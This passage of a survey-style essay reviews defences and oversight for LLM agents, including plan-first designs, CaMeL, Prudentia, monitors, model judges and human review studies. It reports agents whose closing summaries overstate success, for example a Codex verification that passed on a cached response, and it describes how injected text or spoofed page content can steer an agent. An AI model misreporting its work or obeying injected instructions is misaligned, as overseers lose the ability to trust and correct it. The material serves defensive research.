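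Studies of these defences usually report how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent can still finish. The second figure is useful even to a company with no attackers to worry about, because it measures how much a binding plan limits the agent's ordinary work.

### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant commits to reading today's entries and emailing them to the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, because the plan has already fixed them, but it can still change what the email says.

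The protection covers which steps run and in what order, but not the data that passes between them. Suppose the plan for the customer database includes a step in which a model reads each customer's support notes to check whether they asked to keep their account. Text planted in the notes can't make the agent send the customer list to a stranger, but it could make the model misjudge an account, and the deletion step would then remove the wrong one. A manager who compared the log with the plan could miss the mistake, because every step would have run in the right order.

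CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, also checks the data. As Willison describes it, one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values, such as an email address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it applies a rule, such as allowing email only to trusted addresses. If the address came from an untrusted message, the software can ask the user to approve it, much as Osprey asks again before it runs newly generated code.

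Someone has to write and maintain these rules. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and also the risk of approval fatigue.

### What CaMeL's protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software, and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. CaMeL's developers wrote that their system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support that claim with respect to security, but the agent often fails to complete its tasks.

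*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which keeps a reactive loop, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The figure of 29 may be too low, because the researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and were promoting a rival system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks in a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. In 22 of the other 48, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeL's rules appear to have blocked the remaining 26.

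The drop in completed tasks seems to come more from the rules about data than from fixing the steps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completes half as many banking tasks with its rules on as with them off, though the plan is fixed in both cases. Their own agent, which runs on software with machine-checked security proofs, did about as well with its rules on as CaMeL did with its rules off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. So, at least on banking tasks, enforcing rules about data doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks completed.

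Private information can also leak past CaMeL's tracking, for instance through a branch of the program that doesn't run. A company that relies on software to enforce a plan has to trust that software, and CaMeL has no comparable proof.

The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so someone must also document the format of every output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found this documentation necessary for reasonable performance, but describes writing it as a modest job that a team does once for each set of tools.

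### Prudentia: asking people less often

In a benchmark, a blocked action counts against the agent because nobody is there to approve it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider this an unfair comparison. It gives the defended agent no human help, while an undefended agent would in practice need a person to approve every action with consequences. They propose to count those decisions:

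> Human load = the number of actions in completed tasks that the rules don't allow without a person
>
> Completion at k = tasks completed with at most k such actions ÷ all tasks

The agent Prudentia builds on an earlier system called FIDES. Both label data as trusted or untrusted and keep untrusted text in sealed variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading. If the planner opens one, a hidden instruction could influence everything it does afterwards, so consequential actions then generally need a person's approval. FIDES doesn't give its planner these rules, so the planner may open a variable needlessly. Prudentia includes the rules and requires its planner to explain why it needs the text before opening a variable.

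Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* the text, which means vouching for it as trustworthy. Suppose a sales representative emails a manager a list of ten accounts to close. If the agent opens the email without the manager's endorsement, the manager must approve each of the ten deletions. If the manager endorses the email, the agent can make all ten without asking again.

A manager asked to approve an action sees the specific action, such as a deletion, but a manager asked to endorse data sees only a text and has to foresee what the agent will do with it. If an email contains a hidden extra instruction, endorsing the email gives that instruction the same authority as the manager's own request. Endorsing a long email is therefore closer to delegating a goal than to approving a plan, and it makes sense only if the manager can read the whole text and would be content for the agent to act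 on any of it. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar blanket permission for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

The table gives the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Completed with no human decision | With at most one | With no limit | Human load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential action | 35% | 63% | 72% | 52 |
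| FIDES | 57% | 73% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 80% | 7 |

The basic agent needed about three decisions for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven. Prudentia gained almost nothing from a second decision, although these tasks are short.

The design worked less well with GPT-4o, a weaker model. Prudentia completed 43% of tasks without human help, compared with 50% for FIDES, and its human load was three times as high. Running Prudentia with GPT-4o cost roughly four to ten times as much as running a simpler agent with the same rules, though still less than seven cents a task.

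Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent posts comments or votes on simulated websites that contain attacks. Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no human decisions. This benchmark is easy for Prudentia because the agent can post a comment without reading what other users have written.

Nobody approved anything in these experiments. The load is a count of requests, based on the assumption that people would answer them correctly, but the coding testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The count also leaves out failed tasks, in which the agent often kept attempting forbidden actions, so a real user would see more requests than the table shows. People may well read seven requests more carefully than 52, but that would need to be tested separately.

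Fewer approval requests also give people fewer chances to notice ordinary mistakes. The query that selects accounts with no login for 24 weeks instead of 24 months contains no data from outsiders, so software that asked for approval only when data was untrusted would let it delete thousands of active customers. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their method can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

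### Steps that depend on what the agent finds

Fixed plans do best when the user's request already determines the steps. For example, to pay a bill from a file, an agent reads the file and sends the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark require an agent to plan again after seeing a result. They argue that a defence can therefore look good on AgentDojo just by holding the agent to its first plan.

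Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning. The tasks are about twice as long as AgentDojo's, and the material the agent reads includes helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. An agent whose plan has no login step can't finish the purchase. CaMeL and two other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks than they had on AgentDojo.

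The same difficulty arises in data analysis. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed plan can write one database query and chart the results, but can't decide from those results that the question needs another query.

One reply is to write the branches in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes a program that queries a separate vision model about what is there, checks guesses such as "a cookie notice is visible", and follows the matching branch. On 60 tasks with three attempts each, a planner instructed to plan this way succeeded on 58%, compared with 18% for one without those instructions.

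They also tried 109 tasks that an ordinary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been able to do. The version with a fixed plan completed 31 of them (28%) on a single attempt. With five attempts it completed 62 (57%), the figure behind the paper's headline claim. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can recognise the successful one and the failures do no harm, and neither is safe to assume when an agent is deleting accounts.

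Branches leave an attacker some influence, because a web page can contain something that looks like what the plan expects and so steer the agent into a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences that compare different views of the page, and got attacks past both. The attacker can still use only actions that the planner wrote, so a cautious plan is worth having. CaMeL's rules about data are hard to apply here, because a click at a point on the screen can't be interpreted without knowing what is under it.

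### Reviewing a plan with many branches

Foerster and colleagues mention that a person could approve such a plan before it runs, but that would be a lot to review. Their plans average 213 lines of code with about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of a plan goes unused in any given run. A reviewer who reads only the likely path also approves the branches for when something goes wrong, which probably contain the risky actions.

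Software can do some of this reading. Nikolaou and colleagues translate a CaMeL program into a map of every path it could take and use a model checker, a program that searches such maps, to look for a path that breaks a rule. For the customer database, a rule might be:

> Always: if the agent deletes an account, it has already made a backup.

If any branch reaches the deletion without a backup, the checker returns that path to the planner, which can try to repair the plan before any tool runs. In a test based on a security team's work, the checker caught all seven plans that the researchers had deliberately made unsafe. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one of them. The researchers expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. In another example, a user in a hurry told the agent to cut a suspect computer off from the network without the required approval,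 and the checker still applied the rule and rejected the plan.

This should help most with omissions, which people often miss when they read a plausible plan. The checker can confirm that a backup step comes first, but not that the disk will have room for the backup. Nikolaou and colleagues could fully check 22 of the 28 CaMeL rules for AgentDojo in advance. Others depend on facts that exist only once the plan is running, such as who has access to a shared file. The map also simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe plans. If the planner repairs a plan after a person has approved it, the person needs to see the new version, so it makes sense to run the checker before the human review.

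### Checking the result instead of the steps

A company may care little about the order in which an agent reads its tables, and a great deal about which accounts are left at the end. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, replace the list of steps with a contract about results. The user states what should change and what must stay the same, and a separate verifier compares both with what the applications show afterwards:

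> The task is complete only if the observed state contains every requested change and leaves everything protected as it was.

For the customer database, the requested change could be to remove the 412 accounts, and the protected part could be the large client and every account with a login in the past 24 months. The agent may combine queries or read the data in a different order without breaking the contract. The 24-week query would break it, even though that run got a perfect score for following the plan.

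Yang and colleagues tested their system, TaskVM, on 36 tasks across simulated applications, with GPT-5.6 in every role. An attempt passed only if it met all the conditions that applied to it. TaskVM passed 21, an ordinary agent that works from the screen passed 18, and a version that planned first passed 17. A difference of three or four tasks could easily be chance, and the researchers based the tasks on the concept of a contract used in TaskVM. TaskVM also took about nine minutes per task, 2.2 times as long as the ordinary agent. Its clearest advantage was in undoing reversible changes, which it did in four of six trials, while the other two agents had no undo function and did so in none.

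The verifier sees fresh screenshots and none of the acting agent's reasoning, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that a job is done. But it uses the same model as the agent and may misread a screen in the same way. A screenshot also proves only what the screen displays. Yang and colleagues give the example of a booking page that shows a new date but doesn't establish that the airline has processed the refund.

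Timing is a more serious weakness for irreversible work. If the verifier detects that thousands of active customers are missing only after the deletion, it is too late to fix the error unless there is a good backup. The company could run the job on a copy first and apply the contract there, or combine the contract with a check before each deletion.

In a separate study, 37 people supervised recordings of an agent at work, once with TaskVM and once through a chat window. They trusted TaskVM more (5.5 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and felt more able to correct mistakes with it. With each interface, 12 of 35 scored attempts to intervene succeeded at first, and 18 of 35 had succeeded by the end of the task. Yang and colleagues treat these equal rates as a sign that the two conditions were comparable. But people also trusted TaskVM more without intervening any more successfully, which could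 encourage overreliance.

### The gap between checking and acting

A correct plan with correct arguments can still go wrong if the world changes after the check, as it did when the nine customers returned over the weekend. Security researchers call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts as if it were unchanged. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

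Lilienthal and Hong tried warning the agent by having a model rewrite each request to discourage stale checks, but the number of plans with the weakness fell only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor caught 14% of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans. Combining the two tool calls into one had a much larger effect, shortening the gap between check and use from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks. With all three measures together, the share of executed runs with the weakness fell from 12% to 8%, though Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why that share is so much lower than the share of plans.

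Plan approval makes the gap far longer than 1.7 seconds. In the customer database it lasts a weekend, and speeding up the agent won't help. The software has to repeat the check when it acts, as part of the action if possible. Even if a script looks up each customer's last login and then deletes the account, the customer could log in between the two steps. A single database command that deletes the account only if the last login is still older than the cut-off can close that gap.

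A software test works only for conditions that someone thought to include. If a customer phoned over the weekend to ask the company to keep the account, rechecking the login table won't reveal it.

### When a changed plan needs a new approval

An agent can compromise between following a rigid plan and replanning freely by asking again only when a change is material, meaning it could reasonably have altered the person's decision. The table shows how this test applies to the backup that fails because the disk is full.

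| Change to the approved plan | New approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Try the same backup again in ten minutes | No | Same data, same place, and the deletion still waits |
| Back up the accounts in smaller batches | No | The result is the same |
| Copy the customer data to another server | Yes | Different people may be able to read it |
| Remove older backups to make room | Yes | It destroys something the plan never mentioned |
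| Delete the accounts without a backup | Yes | Nobody could then undo a mistake |

The agent shouldn't decide which changes are material, because a model that has misunderstood the job or read a hidden instruction may not flag its next action as unusual. In Prudentia, fixed rules that the model can't switch off trigger the request for approval. A company could use similar rules to require approval for a new tool, a new destination for data or a new irreversible action.

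The software also has to discard what remains of the old plan. TaskVM numbers each version of a task and increases the number when the user revises the goal. It then discards any action the agent was still preparing under the previous version, though it can't reverse one already sent. TaskVM applies this to the user's changes, but the same mechanism could hold back an agent's own revision until someone accepts it.

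A revised plan is harder to review than a new one because part of the work may be done. Yang and colleagues note that the plan alone doesn't show which updates have already taken effect. If the agent stops after deleting 200 of the 412 accounts, the manager needs to know which 200, whether the backup contains them, and what differs from the plan they approved. None of these studies tested how well people judge a request to approve a revised plan, and people may be inclined to accept one just to finish the job.

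Limits on the outcome can reduce how often the agent has to ask. The manager could approve the plan on the conditions that a working backup exists on a company-approved disk before any deletion and that no account with a login in the past 24 months is lost. If the first disk filled up, the agent could use another approved one without asking. If no approved disk had room, it would have to stop and ask before deleting anything.

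## Tests of whether departures can be found afterwards

Software that enforces a plan catches only the departures someone wrote a rule for. To find the others, a person or a model has to compare the record of the work with the request or plan. Recent tests suggest that people and models often miss important differences, even when they have the evidence.

### Decisions the user would want to know about

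*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for "monitors", which are models that review an agent's work and point out decisions a person should check. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from software projects.

SpecGAP tests whether a monitor notices choices that the instructions left open. It starts with a detailed task document and the finished code, then deletes about five requirements from the document. The code still follows the deleted requirements, so it contains choices that the document never mentions. For the customer database, a similar test would check whether the monitor notices that the agent itself decided "inactive" meant 24 months.

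SilentSwap changes the code but not the document. Each example has five changes that contradict the document, yet the project's existing tests still pass. One change might make a grading program accept answers that are similar to the correct one, when the document requires an exact match. To prove each change was real, the researchers wrote an extra test that the original code passes and the changed code fails. The monitor doesn't see these tests.

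FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. A monitor is given the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision. The test excludes both sessions with several such decisions and objections that depended on information missing from the record, so monitoring ordinary sessions is probably harder.

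The monitors worked either from the raw material or from an organised view of it. Ordinary software makes the organised view by grouping each request with the actions and replies that followed, or by linking related pieces of code, and it keeps a pointer to every source. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and are averages across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3.

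| Part | What the score measures | Raw | Organised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements without adding wrong ones | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SpecGAP | Finding the code that implements them | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SpecGAP | Asking the user a question that would settle each gap found | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SilentSwap | Overlap between the lines named and the lines changed | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changes (1 for all five, 0.5 for three or four) | 0.34 | 0.43 |
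| SilentSwap | Explaining the changes (1 for all five, 0.5 for four) | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | Naming the decision (1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial one) | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing evidence that proves the point (0.5 if incomplete or indirect) | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one of the correct pieces of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Monitors missed many gaps, but they usually asked a good question about the ones they noticed. The organised view helped them find the changed code much more than it helped them understand the changes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the overlap score rose from 0.46 to 0.67, while the score for explaining the changes stayed at 0.60.

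These figures probably understate what current models can do, because Sun and colleagues ran all eight with reasoning switched off or set to low. Even so, two other results should concern anyone who plans to delegate now and audit later. In the three models they studied more closely, the share of FeedbackTrace sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of records to 42% for the longest third. Whenever one of these models failed to name the decision from the organised view, the relevant evidence was already in its input, so more detailed logs wouldn't have fixed those failures.

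Raising too many alerts is also a problem. In a separate test, half the examples contained nothing that deserved an alert. Among the real coding sessions, GLM-5.3 with the organised view flagged 54% of those that deserved an alert and 16% of those that didn't, while GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, respectively.

Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 jobs contain a decision that a manager should hear about. At those rates, GLM-5.3 would flag 27 of the 50, along with 152 jobs that were fine. Luna would flag 47 of the 50 and 798 others, which would save the manager little time compared with reviewing every job. Given the raw record instead of the organised view, GLM-5.3 would flag 23 of the 50 and 342 others. With GLM-5.3, the organised view is therefore useful mainly because the manager would spend less time on jobs that were fine, though they would still miss almost half of the important decisions.

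### A model judge for plan adherence

AgentMonBench doesn't compare the work with an approved plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* comes closer. It uses a set of model judges that each examine one aspect of an agent's work, and one of them scores how closely the agent followed the plan it wrote.

This judge first looks for sections of the record labelled as a plan. If there are none, it looks for a plan in the agent's written thinking or to-do list. If it finds none there either, it must answer "I cannot find a plan." Its instructions forbid it from using the agent's actions to fill gaps in the plan. Otherwise, it could infer a plan from those actions and conclude that the agent had followed it perfectly.

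The judge then lists each departure, cites its place in the record, and gives a score from 0 to 3. To score a 3, the agent must complete every step correctly, and any departure must have a stated reason and an unforeseen outside cause. A skipped step counts against the agent even if the result was fine. Unlike the compliance formula for coding agents, which counts phases, this judge reads what happened within each step, so it could in principle notice a query for 24 weeks where the plan specified 24 months.

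If the agent replans, the judge compares the earlier actions with the first plan and the later ones with the new plan. This makes sense for finding faults in an agent, but not for checking whether it stayed within its authority. If the disk is full and the agent writes a new plan without the backup, explains why, and follows the new plan exactly, it could get a 3. A separate judge rates the quality of the new plan, but neither judge checks whether anyone approved it. An auditor would have to give the judge the approved version and say which later versions a person had accepted.

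The researchers tested the judges on 59 records from an agent that does research on the web, in which human experts had marked 281 errors. Six judges together found 267 (95%) and correctly located 241 (86%). The better of two general-purpose judges found 154 and located 138. Some of the advantage may come from having six judges, since each gets its own chance to mention an error.

The adherence judge alone found 58 of the 65 errors that people had classed as failures to follow the plan. It also made 53 other findings, so its precision was only 0.52. The published figures add up only if they cover just the 281 marked errors. In that case, those 53 findings were real errors that people had put in different categories, not false alarms, and the paper gives no rate of false alarms about sound work. A company would need that rate before it relied on the judge.

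The judge's scores were close to a person's. The correlation between them was 0.92, and after the researchers merged the two middle scores, the judge and the person agreed on 86% of records. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.77, compared with 0.35 between the two people who judged household runs for Oota and colleagues. Much of the difference may be because the research agent labelled its plans clearly and because graded scores are easier to agree on than a verdict of "followed" or "not followed".

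The study also covered a coding agent and a data-analysis agent whose records contained no visible plan. Nobody could check their work against a plan, so the researchers had to leave out the adherence judge for both. The other judges could still find mistakes in the work.

### People reviewing finished work

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review tasks an agent had finished, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles. Each person used two interfaces, which were split evenly across 46 sessions. One was a chat window with the request, a progress list and the results. The other added a workflow, a diagram of the steps the agent had taken, and let people open each step to see its inputs and outputs.

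People with the workflow recalled 94% of the agent's main steps on average, compared with 78% for those with only the chat. Participants correctly judged whether the agent had done the job correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the workflow (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%). So people with only the chat could describe most of what the agent had done, but usually failed to notice that something was wrong.

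The workflow's benefit seems to depend on the kind of error:

| Error in the finished job | Noticed with chat only | Noticed with workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The request swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out one of three lists of books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent looked up old customer reviews but didn't use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
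| The agent accepted an invented place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. A reviewer can see a missing branch or a wrong destination in a diagram, but had to read an applicant's CV and question one detail to spot the invented place. In the customer database case, a workflow would probably help a manager notice that the agent never made a backup, but the manager would have to open the query step and read it to find the 24-week query.

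Two of the four errors were in the request itself. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had followed the written request would have passed both jobs. The participants had a chance to catch these errors because they also had a description of the situation and the job's purpose.

People did best when they compared sources, such as the request and the output. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions when they did this, but in only one of the ten when they looked only at the output. Nobody told them how to review, so careful people may have been more likely to compare sources. One participant who approved a faulty job likened it to a bank statement, where you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry.

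Every job contained an error, so a person who rejected everything would have been right every time. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the workflow made people better at judging the work or only more suspicious of it.

The diagram could also be wrong, because a language model helps construct it from the record. Wu and colleagues refined and checked this process on the same tasks they used in the study. The organised view in AgentMonBench is safer in this respect because fixed rules produce it.

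### The agent's closing summary

Someone who comes back to a finished job will usually read the agent's own summary first, and that summary can be misleading. In one of Sun and colleagues' case studies, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to speed up a program and then verify it, including a live check of an outside service. Codex ran the check supplied with the project, all four parts passed, and it reported that verification had passed. But the check could also pass by reusing a stored response. In a second run, extra software made Codex inspect the records, and Codex found that no live request had gone out.

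The first summary described the check accurately but gave a misleading picture of the service. An agent working on the customer database could make the same mistake by reporting "the backup passed its check" when the check had opened last month's backup.

Mistakes in summaries tend to favour the agent. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place, so the change the user wanted to update stayed as it was. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, all claiming completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that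 auditors should spend more of their time on reports of success.

Summaries also leave out most of the work. In the thousands of real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of what they omit is harmless to leave out, since few users want a list of every file the agent opened. But summaries covered the same share of the work whether or not a session later needed human correction, so a reader can't use coverage to tell which sessions will need it.

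The same study found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. This is particularly bad for plan approval, because a manager who compares the summary with the approved plan may see a close match precisely when the agent did something else.

Having a model check the summary may not help much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model compare claims in the summaries with the log, then had 99 of its verdicts checked by hand. The human checker found 63 of the claims unsupported, and the model had accepted 37 of those. These were harder cases that simple matching rules couldn't settle, but the model did so poorly that the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

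When an agent delegates work to other agents, its summary may also rely on their reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that its Opus 5 model can pass such agents' claims on to users without verifying them.

### What an approved plan adds to an audit

An approved plan gives the auditor a fixed record of what someone authorised. Suppose the agent deletes an account with an unpaid invoice. If the manager asked only for the removal of inactive accounts, the manager and the agent's supplier could argue about whether the agent did anything wrong. If the approved plan excluded accounts with unpaid invoices, the deletion is clearly a departure. Because the manager approved the text before the work began, neither can easily reinterpret it afterwards. This works only if the company keeps the approved version and a log of the approval,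 as stricter workflow tools do.

The plan can't provide any evidence of what happened. The agent wrote both the plan and the summary, so a close match between them proves very little. The log is better evidence because the harness records each action as the agent takes it. But a log entry for a successful export shows only that the command finished, and the file might still be empty. An auditor therefore needs different evidence for different questions:

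| Question about the customer database | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Did the manager allow the deletion of accounts with unpaid invoices? | The approved plan and the approval log |
| Did the agent delete any? | The command log, and the database before and after |
| Can the company restore the deleted accounts? | The backup itself, by restoring it on a test machine |
| Was "no login in 24 months" a sensible rule? | People who know the customers |

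An audit against the plan can't settle the last question, because an agent can follow a bad rule faithfully.

None of these studies compared audits of the same work with and without an approved plan, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The benefit probably depends on how the plan is worded. Almost any export would satisfy "back up the accounts", so an auditor would struggle to show that the agent departed from it. "Before any deletion, save all 412 accounts to the company's backup server and restore one as a test" gives the auditor a number, a place and an order of events to check.

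## Usage records, surveys and incident reports

Experiments and benchmarks show what people and agents do on tasks that researchers set, while records of ordinary use cover real work, where mistakes have consequences. But the users in these records chose how closely to supervise the agent, and the records seldom show whether a rejected plan was bad or an accepted one did harm.

### Rejected plans and rejected commands

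The announcement that described the experiment with 1,053 testers also reported that, in their own work, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely and approve many commands by reflex.

That may be right, but people could also reject more plans because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of an agent's decisions, wherever they appear. If each command involves one decision and each plan involves 16 independent ones, the user will reject 3% of commands and 39% of plans while giving every decision the same scrutiny. People may also ask for plans mainly on difficult jobs, where the first idea is more often wrong.

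Users can also reject a plan to have it revised. A manager who wants a cut-off of 36 months instead of 24 might reject a safe plan to get a new draft. If every job ended with an accepted plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean about two rejected drafts for every three jobs. In the Excel experiment by Kumar and colleagues, users also asked for changes to plans that contained no planted errors.

On any of these readings, 39% isn't the rate at which reviewers catch errors. That rate, called d in the earlier cost calculation, is the share of harmful plans that reviewers reject. If five plans in 100 contain a harmful flaw, reviewers who reject 39 plans could catch all five or none, and would catch about two if they chose at random. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans had anything wrong with them.

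The 3% figure is just as ambiguous. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything. Users' settings are better evidence that people don't want to read each request. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether. Instead of approving each action, these users were doing something close to delegating a goal.

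### Harm and output under automated checks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with "auto mode", which relies on the automated classifier from the testers' experiment. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

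These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the system flagged each kind. Those rates could change the result. If the system flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If it flagged manual sessions more often than auto mode sessions, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it is in the published figures.

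Users also chose their own mode. A developer working on a live payment system may keep manual approval because mistakes there are expensive, and such a session has more opportunities for serious harm. Some "manual" sessions may have involved little reading, because many users had written broad rules. The comparison agrees with the experiment on testers, and together they are fairly good evidence that an automated check is better than approving single commands the way people ordinarily do. Neither study compared auto mode with plan approval.

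Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports testing the automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history.

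An approved plan might reduce this problem if it lists the 412 customer accounts, because the check could then compare each deletion with the list. A vague plan might make the problem worse by adding wording that the check could misread as consent. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that people still review the agent's actions themselves.

Anthropic also reports in the announcement that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Developers who write the most code have the most to gain from fewer interruptions, so they may have been the first to adopt it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after, or how many of the extra changes were acceptable. If the share of acceptable changes fell from 90% to 72%, developers would produce no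 more acceptable changes than before.

### How supervision changes with experience

Many users seem to stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything in advance in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

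Anthropic interprets the two trends as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. The trends fit this interpretation but could have other causes. The approval data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have worked that way from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more human input, and that the product started everyone on manual approval by default.

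Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other people interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Watching the agent is also a limited safeguard. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes, and few people will watch closely for that long.

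The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping (35% of stops) was to let the user choose between approaches, while 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. This fits the Excel experiment, in which users gave far more requirements in answer to questions than after reading a plan. However, plan mode may cause some of these stops, and the study can't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

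Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made decisions in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Plan approval is based on roughly this division of labour, but making a decision in conversation isn't the same as approving a written plan. The agent took about 16 actions per instruction when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

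The agent did more work per instruction for users who seemed to know the subject well, taking about 12 actions for experts and five for novices. On the strictest measure of success, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above succeeded in 28% to 33%. This suggests that knowledge of the job makes delegation work better, perhaps because experts specify what matters. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. The study also had no data on whether anyone used the finished code.

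### How professional developers use plans

Usage records can't show why people plan or what they do with the plan afterwards, so researchers have also observed and interviewed developers. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 professionals and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Of the 11 observed developers who were designing something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Usually, then, the person proposed the steps and the agent carried them out, which is the reverse of plan approval.

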